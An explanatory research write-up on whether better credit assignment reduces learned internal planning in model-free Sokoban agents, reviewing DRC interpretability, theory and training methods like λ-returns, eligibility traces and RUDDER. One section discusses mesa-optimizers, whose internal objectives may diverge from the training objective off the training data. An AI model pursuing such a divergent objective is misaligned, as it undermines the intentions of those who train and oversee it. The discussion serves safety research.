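# Testing whether stronger credit assignment reduces learned internal planning

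## The question and the ideas behind it

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more of them. Some agents learn to plan, although nobody wrote a planning procedure into them. Before they move, their neural networks lay out a route and revise it where it fails. The best-studied cases play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Researchers know little about which features of training make such planning appear. One candidate is credit assignment, which means determining which earlier actions caused a later reward so that training can make those actions more or less likely.

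Suppose two Sokoban agents have the same network and train on the same levels. The first trains with a standard method, and the second with a method that is better at linking a push early in a level to a reward fifty moves later. The question is whether the second agent searches less than the first before it moves on a level neither has seen. It might, if training has already taught it which pushes are bad, but it might also search just as much, or more.

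### Reinforcement learning and delayed reward

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and a reward may follow. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π. In the agents discussed here the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step t to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

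$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} R(S_k, A_k)$$

Here T is the last step, R is the reward for taking action A in state S, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy.

Model-based agents have a world model, a component that predicts what will follow from an action, and they can try out moves in it before making them. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, runs a hand-written tree search over a learned model. Model-free agents have no such component. Their training raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The Sokoban agents are model-free, so finding planning inside them was a surprise.

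Delay makes this kind of learning hard. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They illustrate it with a tiny environment in which the agent takes several actions, but only the first determines whether a reward arrives at the end. A training method that strengthens every action in a successful episode will still learn the right first action, because the irrelevant actions also occur in failed episodes and their effects average out. However, it will need many more episodes than a method that singles out the first action. The problem is called long-delay credit assignment when many steps separate the action from its reward.

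### Sokoban and a mistake that cannot be undone

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Sokoban with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step, the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Moving into a box pushes it one square ahead, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target and a further +10 when all four boxes are on targets. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when the puzzle is solved or after roughly 115 to 120 steps.

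Because the agent cannot pull boxes, some errors are permanent. In the level below, # is a wall, $ a box, @ the agent and the full stop a target. The agent has just pushed the box one square to the left.

```
before      after

######      ######
# $@.#      #$@ .#
#    #      #    #
######      ######
```

Before the push, the agent could have solved the level in six moves by going down, left, left and up to get behind the box, then right twice. The push made the level unsolvable, because the box is now in a corner and the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

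In a full level, an agent that has ruined one box can still collect +1 for each of the other three. It misses the last +1 and the +10, but those would have come only at the end, dozens of moves after the bad push. With the discount of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, a reward of 10 due sixty moves later adds only about 1.6 to the return at the moment of the push. The problem is worse in levels where putting the first box on a convenient target blocks the way for the rest. There the bad push earns an immediate +1, and a training method that uses only the next few steps will reinforce it.

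An agent can avoid such errors by learning which pushes tend to end badly, or by working out the consequences in the current level. Learned patterns alone are hard to rely on in Sokoban. The game is PSPACE-complete when boards can be any size, so no known method solves every level efficiently, and small differences in the walls can decide whether a push is safe.

### Planning when acting, planning in training, and amortization

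"Planning" can mean two activities that bear on this question in opposite ways. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve its next choice, from background planning, in which it uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. The two can be alternatives for the same task, and Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared them in tasks that demand fast responses. Classical forms of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but modern forms could match or beat it when the agent had to learn as well as plan.

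Background planning is itself a way to assign credit. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, studied agents that use a model during training to spread new information to their predictions, either forwards from a state or backwards to the states that could have led to it. The experimenter could therefore change background planning as part of the comparison between the two Sokoban agents, but measures planning inside the network at decision time. "Internal planning" will refer only to this second kind.

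The alternative to planning at decision time is amortization, which means storing answers in the weights during training so that the agent does not have to compute them when it acts. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts a direct optimizer, which works out a new response in each situation, with an amortized one, which has learned a mapping from situations to responses. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but using it takes little, so the computation spent on training is spread over many uses. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) puts the distinction mathematically. An iterative method solves a separate optimization problem for each state, whereas an amortized method fits one set of parameters to all the states in its data. The paper classifies standard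 model-free learning as amortized and most planning algorithms as iterative.

When a box is beside a corner, an amortized Sokoban agent would simply give a low probability to the bad push. A planning agent would represent the push and the stuck box that follows, then reject the route. Both agents leave the box alone, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching them play this position.

That classification describes training algorithms and does not specify what a trained network does internally. For some problems, the best mapping from situations to answers may compute the answer on the spot. Conjecture's post tentatively raises this possibility and suggests that such a mapping would be hard to implement in networks with a fixed number of processing steps and no recurrence. The Sokoban agents do not have that limitation. Most of them use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent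 network that carries its internal state from one move to the next and can run its layers several times per move.

### What counts as planning, and what counts as search

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning assume an explicit world model, so they exclude model-free agents from the start. Bush and colleagues dropped that assumption. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

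1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences, by whatever means.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The third condition rules out a network whose activations merely happen to predict its behavior. Bush and colleagues concluded that a DRC agent meets all three.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make a finer distinction, between causally representing a plan and searching. They call a plan causally represented if a simple model can read the agent's future actions from its activations, and if editing those activations changes the actions to match. To search, the agent must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate the predicted outcome of each, and select the one with the highest value. An agent that keeps a single route in its activations and repairs it after finding a wall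 in the way would be planning under Bush and colleagues' definition, but it would not be searching.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that their DRC does not search in the stricter sense, because they found no sign that it computes and compares the values of rival plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described a mechanism in the same network by which stronger path segments suppress conflicting weaker ones. This is closer to choosing among rival plans, but the rivals are only fragments of plans, and a strong activation need not represent a high predicted value. If the DRC never searched in the strict sense, changing its training could not make it search less, but could still reduce its internal planning. It is therefore safer to frame the hypothesis as a claim about planning and to treat search as a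 separate, more demanding measurement.

### Mesa-optimization and the choice of training method

The wider question comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no such search. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. They were concerned about safety because a mesa-optimizer pursues its own internal objective, which may match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere.

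They asked which conditions favor mesa-optimizers, and their reasoning starts from a division of labor. Training can do the optimizing and leave behind a set of well-tuned heuristics, or it can build a network that optimizes at run time. A toy model expresses the trade-off. Suppose the environment has N kinds of instance, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total optimization power P, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Giving the network the ability to apply an amount x of optimization at run time costs f(x). Training spreads whatever is left over across the N instances, while the network can apply x in full to each one. The best x is then

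$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As N grows, tuning heuristics for every instance becomes impractical, and run-time optimization works better. Hubinger and colleagues add other conditions, such as memory that persists between steps, which favors mesa-optimizers, and a penalty on computing time, which works against them. They do not list credit assignment. If better credit assignment can do what search would otherwise do, it belongs on the list, and developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely through their choice of training method.

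The toy model does not settle whether it can. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, which does not depend on P. If better credit assignment gets more out of every training step, the best amount of run-time optimization stays the same, or rises if P was previously too small to reach it. If better credit assignment instead makes only the tuning of heuristics more efficient, by a factor c, the condition becomes f′(x) = N/c. Then x falls, provided that each further unit of run-time optimization takes more to produce than the last. The result therefore depends largely on whether better credit assignment helps a network learn heuristics more than it helps the network learn to plan. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as resting on questionable simplifications, and it can only help identify where the disagreement lies.

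### The hypothesis

In a form that an experiment could refute, the claim is this: *among agents that share a network design, a set of levels and a reward scheme, and that solve the same share of levels, those whose training assigns credit better across long delays do less internal planning when they act.*

"Better" credit assignment has to be measured in the training runs, because a method presented as an improvement may not deliver one on Sokoban. "Less internal planning" has to show up in both the network and the agent's behavior. We would expect agents that plan less to gain less from extra time to compute before the first move, and to change course less when an experimenter edits the plan in their activations. The agents being compared have to solve the same share of levels, since a poor agent may plan little only because it hasn't learned how. If the agents with better credit assignment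 plan as much as the others, or more, the hypothesis is false. A result too noisy to distinguish these outcomes would neither support nor refute it.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Bush and colleagues left to future work how training factors affect the emergence of planning. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had teams of AI agents reinvestigate whether a model-free Sokoban player forms plans, but the teams received one finished network, so its training never varied. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) and *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) test new ways of assigning credit on Sokoban, but they use models that produce their actions as text and can do some of their planning in that text, outside the hidden activations. The second paper also stops each episode after 15 steps, which leaves little room for a long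 delay between a push and its reward.

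## Reasons to expect less planning, more planning or no change

A small extension of the toy model from Hubinger and colleagues covers the case in which better credit assignment also makes planning easier to learn. Suppose it makes the tuning of heuristics a times as efficient and divides the cost of building a planner by b. The best amount of run-time optimization, x, then satisfies

$$f'(x) = N \cdot \frac{b}{a}$$

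with N and f(x) as before. Under the same conditions as before, x falls when a is larger than b, rises when b is larger than a, and stays where it was when the two are equal. The arguments for these three outcomes can go by the names substitution, complementarity and indifference.

### Substitution: stored first moves replace computed ones

Training strengthens a computation if it earns more reward than what the network would otherwise have done. It therefore strengthens planning only where planning leads to a better action. In a Sokoban level, for example, the first push might need to move a box away from the nearest target to keep a corridor open, with the reward for this push arriving fifty moves later. With weak credit assignment, the policy does not learn to make the push without planning, so an agent that works out the consequences before moving has a large advantage.

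With strong credit assignment, training directly raises the probability of the right push, so the policy already favors that move when a similar position comes up again. Planning would then lead to the same move and add no reward, so the updates that would have built or maintained the planning computation shrink. If direct learning substitutes for planning in this way, stronger credit assignment should reduce planning, as hypothesized, and the reduction should be largest in positions that resemble the training levels.

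Taufeeque and colleagues found that as training went on, their DRC's gain from extra thinking time kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, which fits this account. The agent may have started relying on stored answers on the easier levels first. But it may also have become good enough at medium levels to leave little room for improvement.

The argument applies only if situations recur or generalize easily. A box in a corner is a local pattern, so a network that recognizes it in one level can recognize it in all of them. But walls at the other end of the board can determine whether a push blocks the last box's route, so credit assigned in one level can favor the wrong push in another that looks almost the same.

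It is also unclear why planning would disappear once it became redundant. A DRC runs the same number of ticks per move whether or not it uses them to plan, and its training doesn't penalize computation within a move. Planning might fade as training reuses its weights for other functions, but that could be slow. Substitution is therefore a better reason to expect that an agent never learns to plan than to expect that it loses planning it has already learned.

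### Complementarity: a planner also has to be learned

In a model-free agent, planning is itself a product of reward. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC and trained it with updates of this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto (g_t - v_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, g is an estimate of the return that followed action a, and v is the return the network predicted. The update propagates back through the ticks that produced the action, so it adjusts any computation in those ticks that planned a route.

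If g mostly reflects the next few rewards, training weakens the computation behind a plan that gives up an early +1 to solve the whole level, whereas better credit assignment strengthens it.

Stronger credit assignment could also increase planning by reducing noise. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training by small steps can find an algorithm only if there is a path to it along which performance mostly improves. A large part of a planning algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, so the early gains are likely to be small. The number of episodes needed to distinguish a gain of size Δ from noise with standard deviation σ grows roughly as σ²/Δ². Halving the noise therefore cuts the number of episodes to a quarter, and training may then keep a partly built planner whose benefit would otherwise have been too small to detect. On this view, planning appears sooner and there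 is more of it after a given amount of training, especially on new levels, where stored answers often fail.

Some evidence suggests that reward can increase search in puzzles of this kind. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a model that writes out imagined plans for box puzzles before it acts. Once the model began to branch, it explored an average of 1.70 branches before this training and 1.95 after 150 steps. It also began to combine two formats it already had, writing a complete plan, predicting the outcome, and writing another plan if the first seemed to fail. But supervised training had already taught the model to imagine plans, and the comparison varies the amount of reinforcement learning, not the quality of credit assignment. The result therefore makes complementarity plausible but does not test it.

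The weak point of the complementarity argument is that a cleaner signal also trains heuristics. A rule such as "keep boxes out of corners" is useful even if the network has learned nothing else. Heuristics may therefore improve first, leaving much less reward for planning to add. Complementarity holds only if planning benefits more than heuristics do, which is most likely on levels where heuristics have stopped improving.

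### When reward alone makes thinking worthwhile

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies a formal version of this problem. The agent has a thought state, τ, in addition to the environment state, s. It can take thought actions, which change τ but not s and earn no reward. Because the policy depends on both s and τ, a thought action can switch the agent from one way of behaving to another.

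They proved that an optimal policy never takes thought actions. If the best course were to think for k steps and then act, the agent could do better by taking the same action immediately, because each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by γ. Thinking can still appear on the way to the optimum. When training improves a policy exactly, it replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

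$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > \max_a q(s,\tau,a)$$

where τ′ is the thought state that follows, v is the expected return from there under the current policy, and q is the expected return after taking ordinary action a. The agent must therefore already contain a better way of behaving that thinking can switch on.

The example is a corridor of ten states with a reward at the right-hand end. In one thought state the agent walks left, away from the reward, and in the other it walks right. After one round of policy improvement, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks. After four rounds it walks directly when near the goal but still thinks first when far away, and after ten rounds it no longer thinks.

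This procedure computes the exact value of every action, so its credit assignment is perfect. It produces thinking in the early rounds, which is consistent with complementarity, and removes it in the late rounds, which is consistent with substitution. An experimenter who measured planning only once could therefore find support for either, depending on when they measured it.

The result applies only partly to Sokoban. Hanna and Corrado distinguish thinking as an action that the agent selects from computation inside its policy, and a DRC's ticks are computation inside the policy. The closest match to a thinking action is staying put for a step while the hidden state keeps changing. With a discount of 0.97, and ignoring the small penalty per step, one such step is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than 3 percent, and five only if they raise it by more than 16 percent.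 Ticks within a move cause no such delay, so even a tiny benefit could sustain planning there.

The proof that thinking disappears also assumes that the policy can copy the better action into every state where it used to think. A table with an entry for each state can do this, but a network that must handle a practically unlimited number of levels cannot. Thinking did not disappear in Hanna and Corrado's own experiment with a neural network. They first trained the network to walk to either of two corners of a small grid, then rewarded it for visiting both in order. Thought actions fell from about 30 percent of its steps to about 15 percent and stayed there, which is roughly two per episode, one to start each half of the route.

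### Indifference: a faster way to the same place

Some methods of credit assignment don't change which behavior is best. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proposed reward redistribution, which moves a delayed reward to the earlier steps that caused it, and proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned exponentially faster than a standard one.

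If credit assignment affects only speed, something else must determine whether a trained agent plans. The obvious candidate is the need to solve unseen levels with a limited number of weights. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a broad class of environments, a small circuit of fixed depth can represent the rules, but a fixed-depth circuit for the optimal value of each action must be exponentially large. A network facing such a task can therefore fit the rules but not the optimal values. Hubinger and colleagues similarly point out that a list of every turn in one long maze takes more space than a general procedure for solving mazes. If this argument is right, two Sokoban agents that solve the same share of levels should plan equally, regardless of how their training assigned credit.

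Equal optimal policies are weak evidence of equal planning, because a policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and networks with different internal workings can implement the same policy. Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not establish the connection, because it covers environments constructed for the proof and concerns exact values, whereas an agent can solve most Sokoban levels with rough values.

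The guarantee that reward redistribution preserves the best policy also may not hold for Sokoban agents. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assumed that rewards do not lose value with delay, but Sokoban agents usually train with a discount. With a discount of 0.97 per move, moving a reward of 10 to a push made sixty moves earlier raises its value at the time of the push from about 1.6 to 10, which can change which policy is best.

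The argument depends most on training reaching the same result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, since learning can settle at stable points that are not optimal. They also proved that one common way of learning values needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. A difference in speed that large would change what an agent learns in any realistic length of training. The order of learning may also matter, because whichever the agent learns first, heuristics or planning, leaves less reward for the other to gain. Two agents could then solve the same share of levels with different mixtures of the two.

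### Ten levels and 900,000 levels

How much planning perfect credit assignment could replace depends on the levels used for training and testing. Suppose one agent trains on ten fixed Sokoban levels and is tested on the same ten, while another trains on 900,000 levels, the size of Guez and colleagues' training set, and is tested on new ones. Both train for 250 million steps, as Bush and colleagues' agent did. If every episode lasted 120 steps, the first agent would play each of its levels about 208,000 times and the second about twice.

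Sokoban has no randomness, so a fixed list of moves can solve a known level. For ten levels with up to 120 moves each, the agent has to store at most 1,200 choices among five actions, or less than 3,000 bits. Perfect credit assignment would identify a correct choice at every step. Once the weights hold these choices, the agent needs only to recognize the level and replay the solution, and planning cannot raise its return any further.

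The same approach fails for the second agent. Storing its training solutions move by move would take up to 250 million bits, about eight times the capacity of a million 32-bit weights. Even unlimited storage would not be enough, because the agent is tested on levels it did not train on. Perfect credit assignment would identify the right move for every position in training, but the agent would still need a rule for positions it has never seen. That rule may be a set of heuristics, a planning procedure or a mix of both.

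Guez and colleagues came close to perfect credit assignment by training networks to imitate an expert player. Every position came with the correct move, so there was no delayed reward to trace back to earlier moves. The larger network, DRC(3,3), still predicted moves on new levels better than the smaller DRC(1,1), although their errors on small training sets were similar. Correct labels therefore did not determine what the networks learned to do on unfamiliar levels. The experiment measured how accurately the networks predicted moves, but did not test whether they planned.

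Agents in other games also store answers when they train on few levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) trained agents on a single level of a game called Zelda. They came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. The number of levels needed to prevent this varies widely. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on familiar and new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still found a noticeable gap after training on 16,000 levels of a game called CoinRun.

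The number of training levels at which storing answers stops being enough also depends on the network. After training on 10,000 Sokoban levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower.

An agent may also fail to learn a small set of levels. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more. They suggest that a large set provides a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones, and that without this progression an agent may never succeed on the hard ones. Stronger credit assignment cannot help with levels the agent never solves, because the agent never receives the reward for solving them.

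### World models without search

A separate line of theory might seem to settle the matter in favor of planning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to pursue a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outside observer can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of this estimate is at most

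$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, that is about 0.075. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. One might require an action to produce a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the result's probability. Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

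Richens and colleagues prove that the model exists but, as they acknowledge, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem concerns information that an observer can extract from the policy, and an enormous table listing the right action for every goal would contain the same information without any search.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they cannot fully observe. A further result needs only goals that offer two alternatives. In the partially observable case, an agent can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by making one informed choice and then moving at random, so it must know which outcome is more likely but doesn't need to plan a route. Cifuentes says that a penalty for taking time might make the result false,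 and Sokoban has such a penalty.

Sokoban also violates other assumptions of the theorems. Both require every state to be reachable from every other, but some pushes in Sokoban are irreversible, and a Sokoban agent trains on one kind of goal instead of a wide range. Even if the theorems did apply, they would not help decide between the three arguments. The bound depends on how well the agent performs, not on how it learned, so two equally capable agents would get the same guarantee. Finding that both represent how boxes move would not show whether one plans less.

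The table gives each argument's prediction for an agent with stronger credit assignment, compared with one that has weaker credit assignment and solves the same share of levels. Familiar levels are those the agents trained on.

| Argument | Familiar levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Less planning, especially if the levels are few and often repeated | Less planning where stored patterns carry over, as with boxes in corners; little change elsewhere |
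| Complementarity | More planning early in training, fading as the agent stores answers | More planning, and sooner |
| Indifference | No difference; both agents may plan little if the levels are few | No difference; both agents plan to the extent that the task requires |

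## Ways to strengthen credit assignment, and their side effects

To test these predictions, an experimenter needs training runs that differ in credit assignment and, ideally, in nothing else. But every available method of strengthening credit assignment also changes the goal, the noise in the updates or what the network learns to predict, and some of these side effects could affect planning on their own.

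### How the standard agent assigns credit

The natural baseline is the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, a DRC with three layers and three ticks per move. They used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play at once and send stretches of play to a central learner, which updates the weights. Each stretch covered 20 moves (the unroll length). The discount γ was 0.97, as was the trace parameter λ, which controls how much training relies on observed rewards instead of the agent's own value estimates.

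To see what λ does, start with the n-step return. It adds up the next n observed rewards and lets the value function V stand in for everything after them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With a small n, the estimate inherits any mistakes in V. With a large n, it depends on whatever the agent happened to do next. The λ-return is a weighted average over every n:

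$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)}$$

At λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and then the value function V, and at λ = 1 it uses all the rewards to the end of the episode.

The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. Subtracting V from the λ-return gives the estimate of it that the policy update uses. As Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, write it, the estimate is a sum of one-step errors:

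$$G_t^{\lambda} - V(S_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Each δ measures how much better or worse things turned out over one step than V had predicted. The δ from k steps after an action counts towards that action with weight (γλ)^k. For the Sokoban agent, γλ is about 0.94, so the weight is 0.30 at 20 steps and 0.16 at 30.

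IMPALA departs slightly from this formula. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a correction called V-trace because the copies play with weights that are a few updates old. V-trace multiplies λ at each step by the learner's probability for the action divided by the copy's, up to a cap. If the learner has since made an action less likely, credit fades faster than (γλ)^k. V-trace also gives later errors about 3 percent more weight in the policy update than in the value update, which matters little here.

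The unroll length matters much more. Each update covers only a 20-step stretch of play, so an action can be credited with errors from at most 19 steps later, and the average action has fewer than ten steps left in its stretch. A reward that arrives 30 steps after a push never appears in the same update as the push, so it can affect the push's credit only through the value function, V. V must first learn, from later stretches, that certain positions tend to lead to the reward. When another push leads to such a position, the value estimate at the end of the stretch passes some of the credit back. Credit for a reward 60 steps away has to pass through at least three of these estimates.

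If V were perfectly accurate, the error δ at the moment of the push would already equal the push's advantage, because Sokoban has no randomness, and λ would make no difference on average. Long-delay credit assignment in this agent therefore depends mostly on how accurate V is. But V and the policy are outputs of the same recurrent layers, which may have to compute where the boxes can go in order to estimate whether a position is still solvable. So a treatment that changes how V learns may change planning directly, whether or not it improves credit assignment.

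### Changing the discount, the unroll length or λ

Raising γ, which looks like the simplest treatment, increases the weight on every later reward, but it also changes the problem the agent is solving, since training maximizes the discounted return. Suppose one push earns +1 immediately but makes the level unsolvable, and another leads to the final +10 after 80 moves, with all other rewards equal. At γ = 0.97, the +10 is worth only 0.87 when the agent chooses, so even flawless credit assignment would teach it to make the first push. At γ = 0.99, the +10 is worth 4.5, so the agent would learn to make the second.

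Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, instead treat discounting as a way to reduce noise when the real aim is the undiscounted return, which they argue is closer to how researchers use it in practice. On their view, a higher γ improves credit assignment because a low one suppresses the link between early actions and late rewards. Raising γ would still be a poor treatment here, because it also makes waiting reduce the agent's return by less. Standing still for one step to compute is justified by a gain of 3 percent at γ = 0.97 but only about 1 percent at 0.99, so the agent might deliberate more for reasons unrelated to credit.

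A longer unroll leaves the goal unchanged and lets one update cover more of the delay between a push and its reward, but it also changes how the network's memory learns. The learner sends each error back through the recurrent state to the computation that produced it, but no further than the start of the unroll. At three ticks per move, an error can travel back through up to 60 ticks in a 20-move unroll and up to 120 in a 40-move unroll. If the network lays out a route at move 1 and follows it at move 30, the 40-move unroll can strengthen the computation that laid out the route, but the 20-move unroll cannot reach it. If the agent with the longer unroll planned more, the cause could be either the wider coverage of delayed rewards or the change in how its memory learns.

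Longer stretches also have practical side effects. Bush and colleagues used batches of 16, so if each item in a batch is one stretch, an update covers 320 moves. Training for 250 million moves then allows about 780,000 updates. Doubling the length of a stretch halves either the number of updates or the number of stretches in each update. The copies also play for longer with outdated weights, because they fetch new ones only between stretches.

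An experimenter could separate the two effects by computing the λ-return over whole episodes and then cutting the episodes into 20-move pieces for the update. Later rewards would then count towards the targets for earlier moves, but the update would backpropagate errors no further through the memory. The data would be older by the time of the update, because the learner has to wait for each episode to finish.

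Changing λ alone is cleaner because it leaves the goal, the unroll and the network unchanged. The table gives the weight (γλ)^k at γ = 0.97 for four values of λ. The last two columns apply only if the unroll is longer than 20 or 30 steps.

| λ | 5 steps later | 10 steps later | 20 steps later | 30 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
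| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The baseline λ is already near the top of its range, so λ is better suited to weakening credit assignment than to strengthening it. Weakening it is enough for a test because the hypothesis concerns the difference between two agents. But a higher λ does not always improve credit assignment. It reduces bias from errors in V but increases variance from the agent's later moves. Bush and colleagues' agent sampled moves from its policy during training, so a good push may be followed by a blunder, and at λ = 1 the blunder's full effect on the return counts against the push. Elelimy and colleagues add that when a network cannot represent the true values exactly, λ also affects which approximation training converges to. Even changing λ therefore changes what the shared layers learn to predict.

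### Eligibility traces

The learner can also assign credit without waiting for the end of a stretch. An eligibility trace keeps a running record, for each weight in the network, of how much that weight contributed to recent value estimates:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla V(S_t)$$

When an error δ occurs, the learner changes every weight in proportion to its trace. If the weights stay fixed during an episode, the total change is the same as with the λ-return. The trace can last the whole episode, so an error 30 steps after a push is credited to that push immediately, scaled by a factor of 0.16.

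Traces were rare in deep reinforcement learning until recently because most researchers believed that they did not work with neural networks. The trace-based method of Elelimy and colleagues beat StreamQ, an earlier method that also learns from each step as it happens, on every game in MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games. Optimizers such as Adam remained an obstacle because they adjust the size of each weight's update during training. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) proved that traces match the λ-return under these adjustments only if the trace includes the step size, and that Adam's step sizes cannot be included while the agent is acting. With an optimizer designed for this purpose, their agents matched or beat PPO, a standard method that stores recent play, on most of the simulated robot tasks tested.

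In Sokoban, traces could extend credit beyond 20 moves without a longer unroll. But Bush and colleagues trained with Adam, so the baseline would also need the new optimizer used with traces. The experimenter would also have to hold constant how far each ∇V reaches back through the recurrent memory, or the problem with longer unrolls would return.

Like the λ-return, traces measure relevance by elapsed time, so a pointless step just before a reward gets more credit than the earlier push that made the reward possible. Traces also credit only the path the agent took. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2020) addresses this second problem by learning the average trace for each state, so that one reward also updates other paths that could have led there. In a small grid world, this method spread credit for the first reward over earlier, unrewarded episodes,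 while an ordinary trace updated only the latest path. Sokoban would be harder, because exact positions rarely recur among 900,000 levels and the average trace would have to generalize between them.

### RUDDER: paying for the push when it happens

Reward redistribution deals with the delay itself. In RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a second network to predict an episode's total reward. It is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and it reads the episode step by step and gives a new prediction g after each step. The method then credits each step with the change in the prediction:

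$$R'_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

The first step's reward is the first prediction. A correction at the end accounts for any error in the final prediction, so the new rewards always add up to the original total.

Attributing the prediction to individual moves is called contribution analysis. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways to do it, but preferred taking differences between successive predictions because the other methods use information from later in the episode and tend to produce noisier rewards. Even so, a predictor can miss the decisive move. The last board of a Sokoban level shows whether the agent has solved it, so a network could predict the total reward from that board without learning anything about the early pushes. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the predictor the changes between successive steps, so it has to store important events.

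Redistribution preserves the best policies because it leaves each episode's total reward unchanged. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the ranking of policies stays the same, even when the predictor is poor. With a perfect predictor, the expected sum of future rewards after redistribution is zero at every step, so the agent can learn the value of an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

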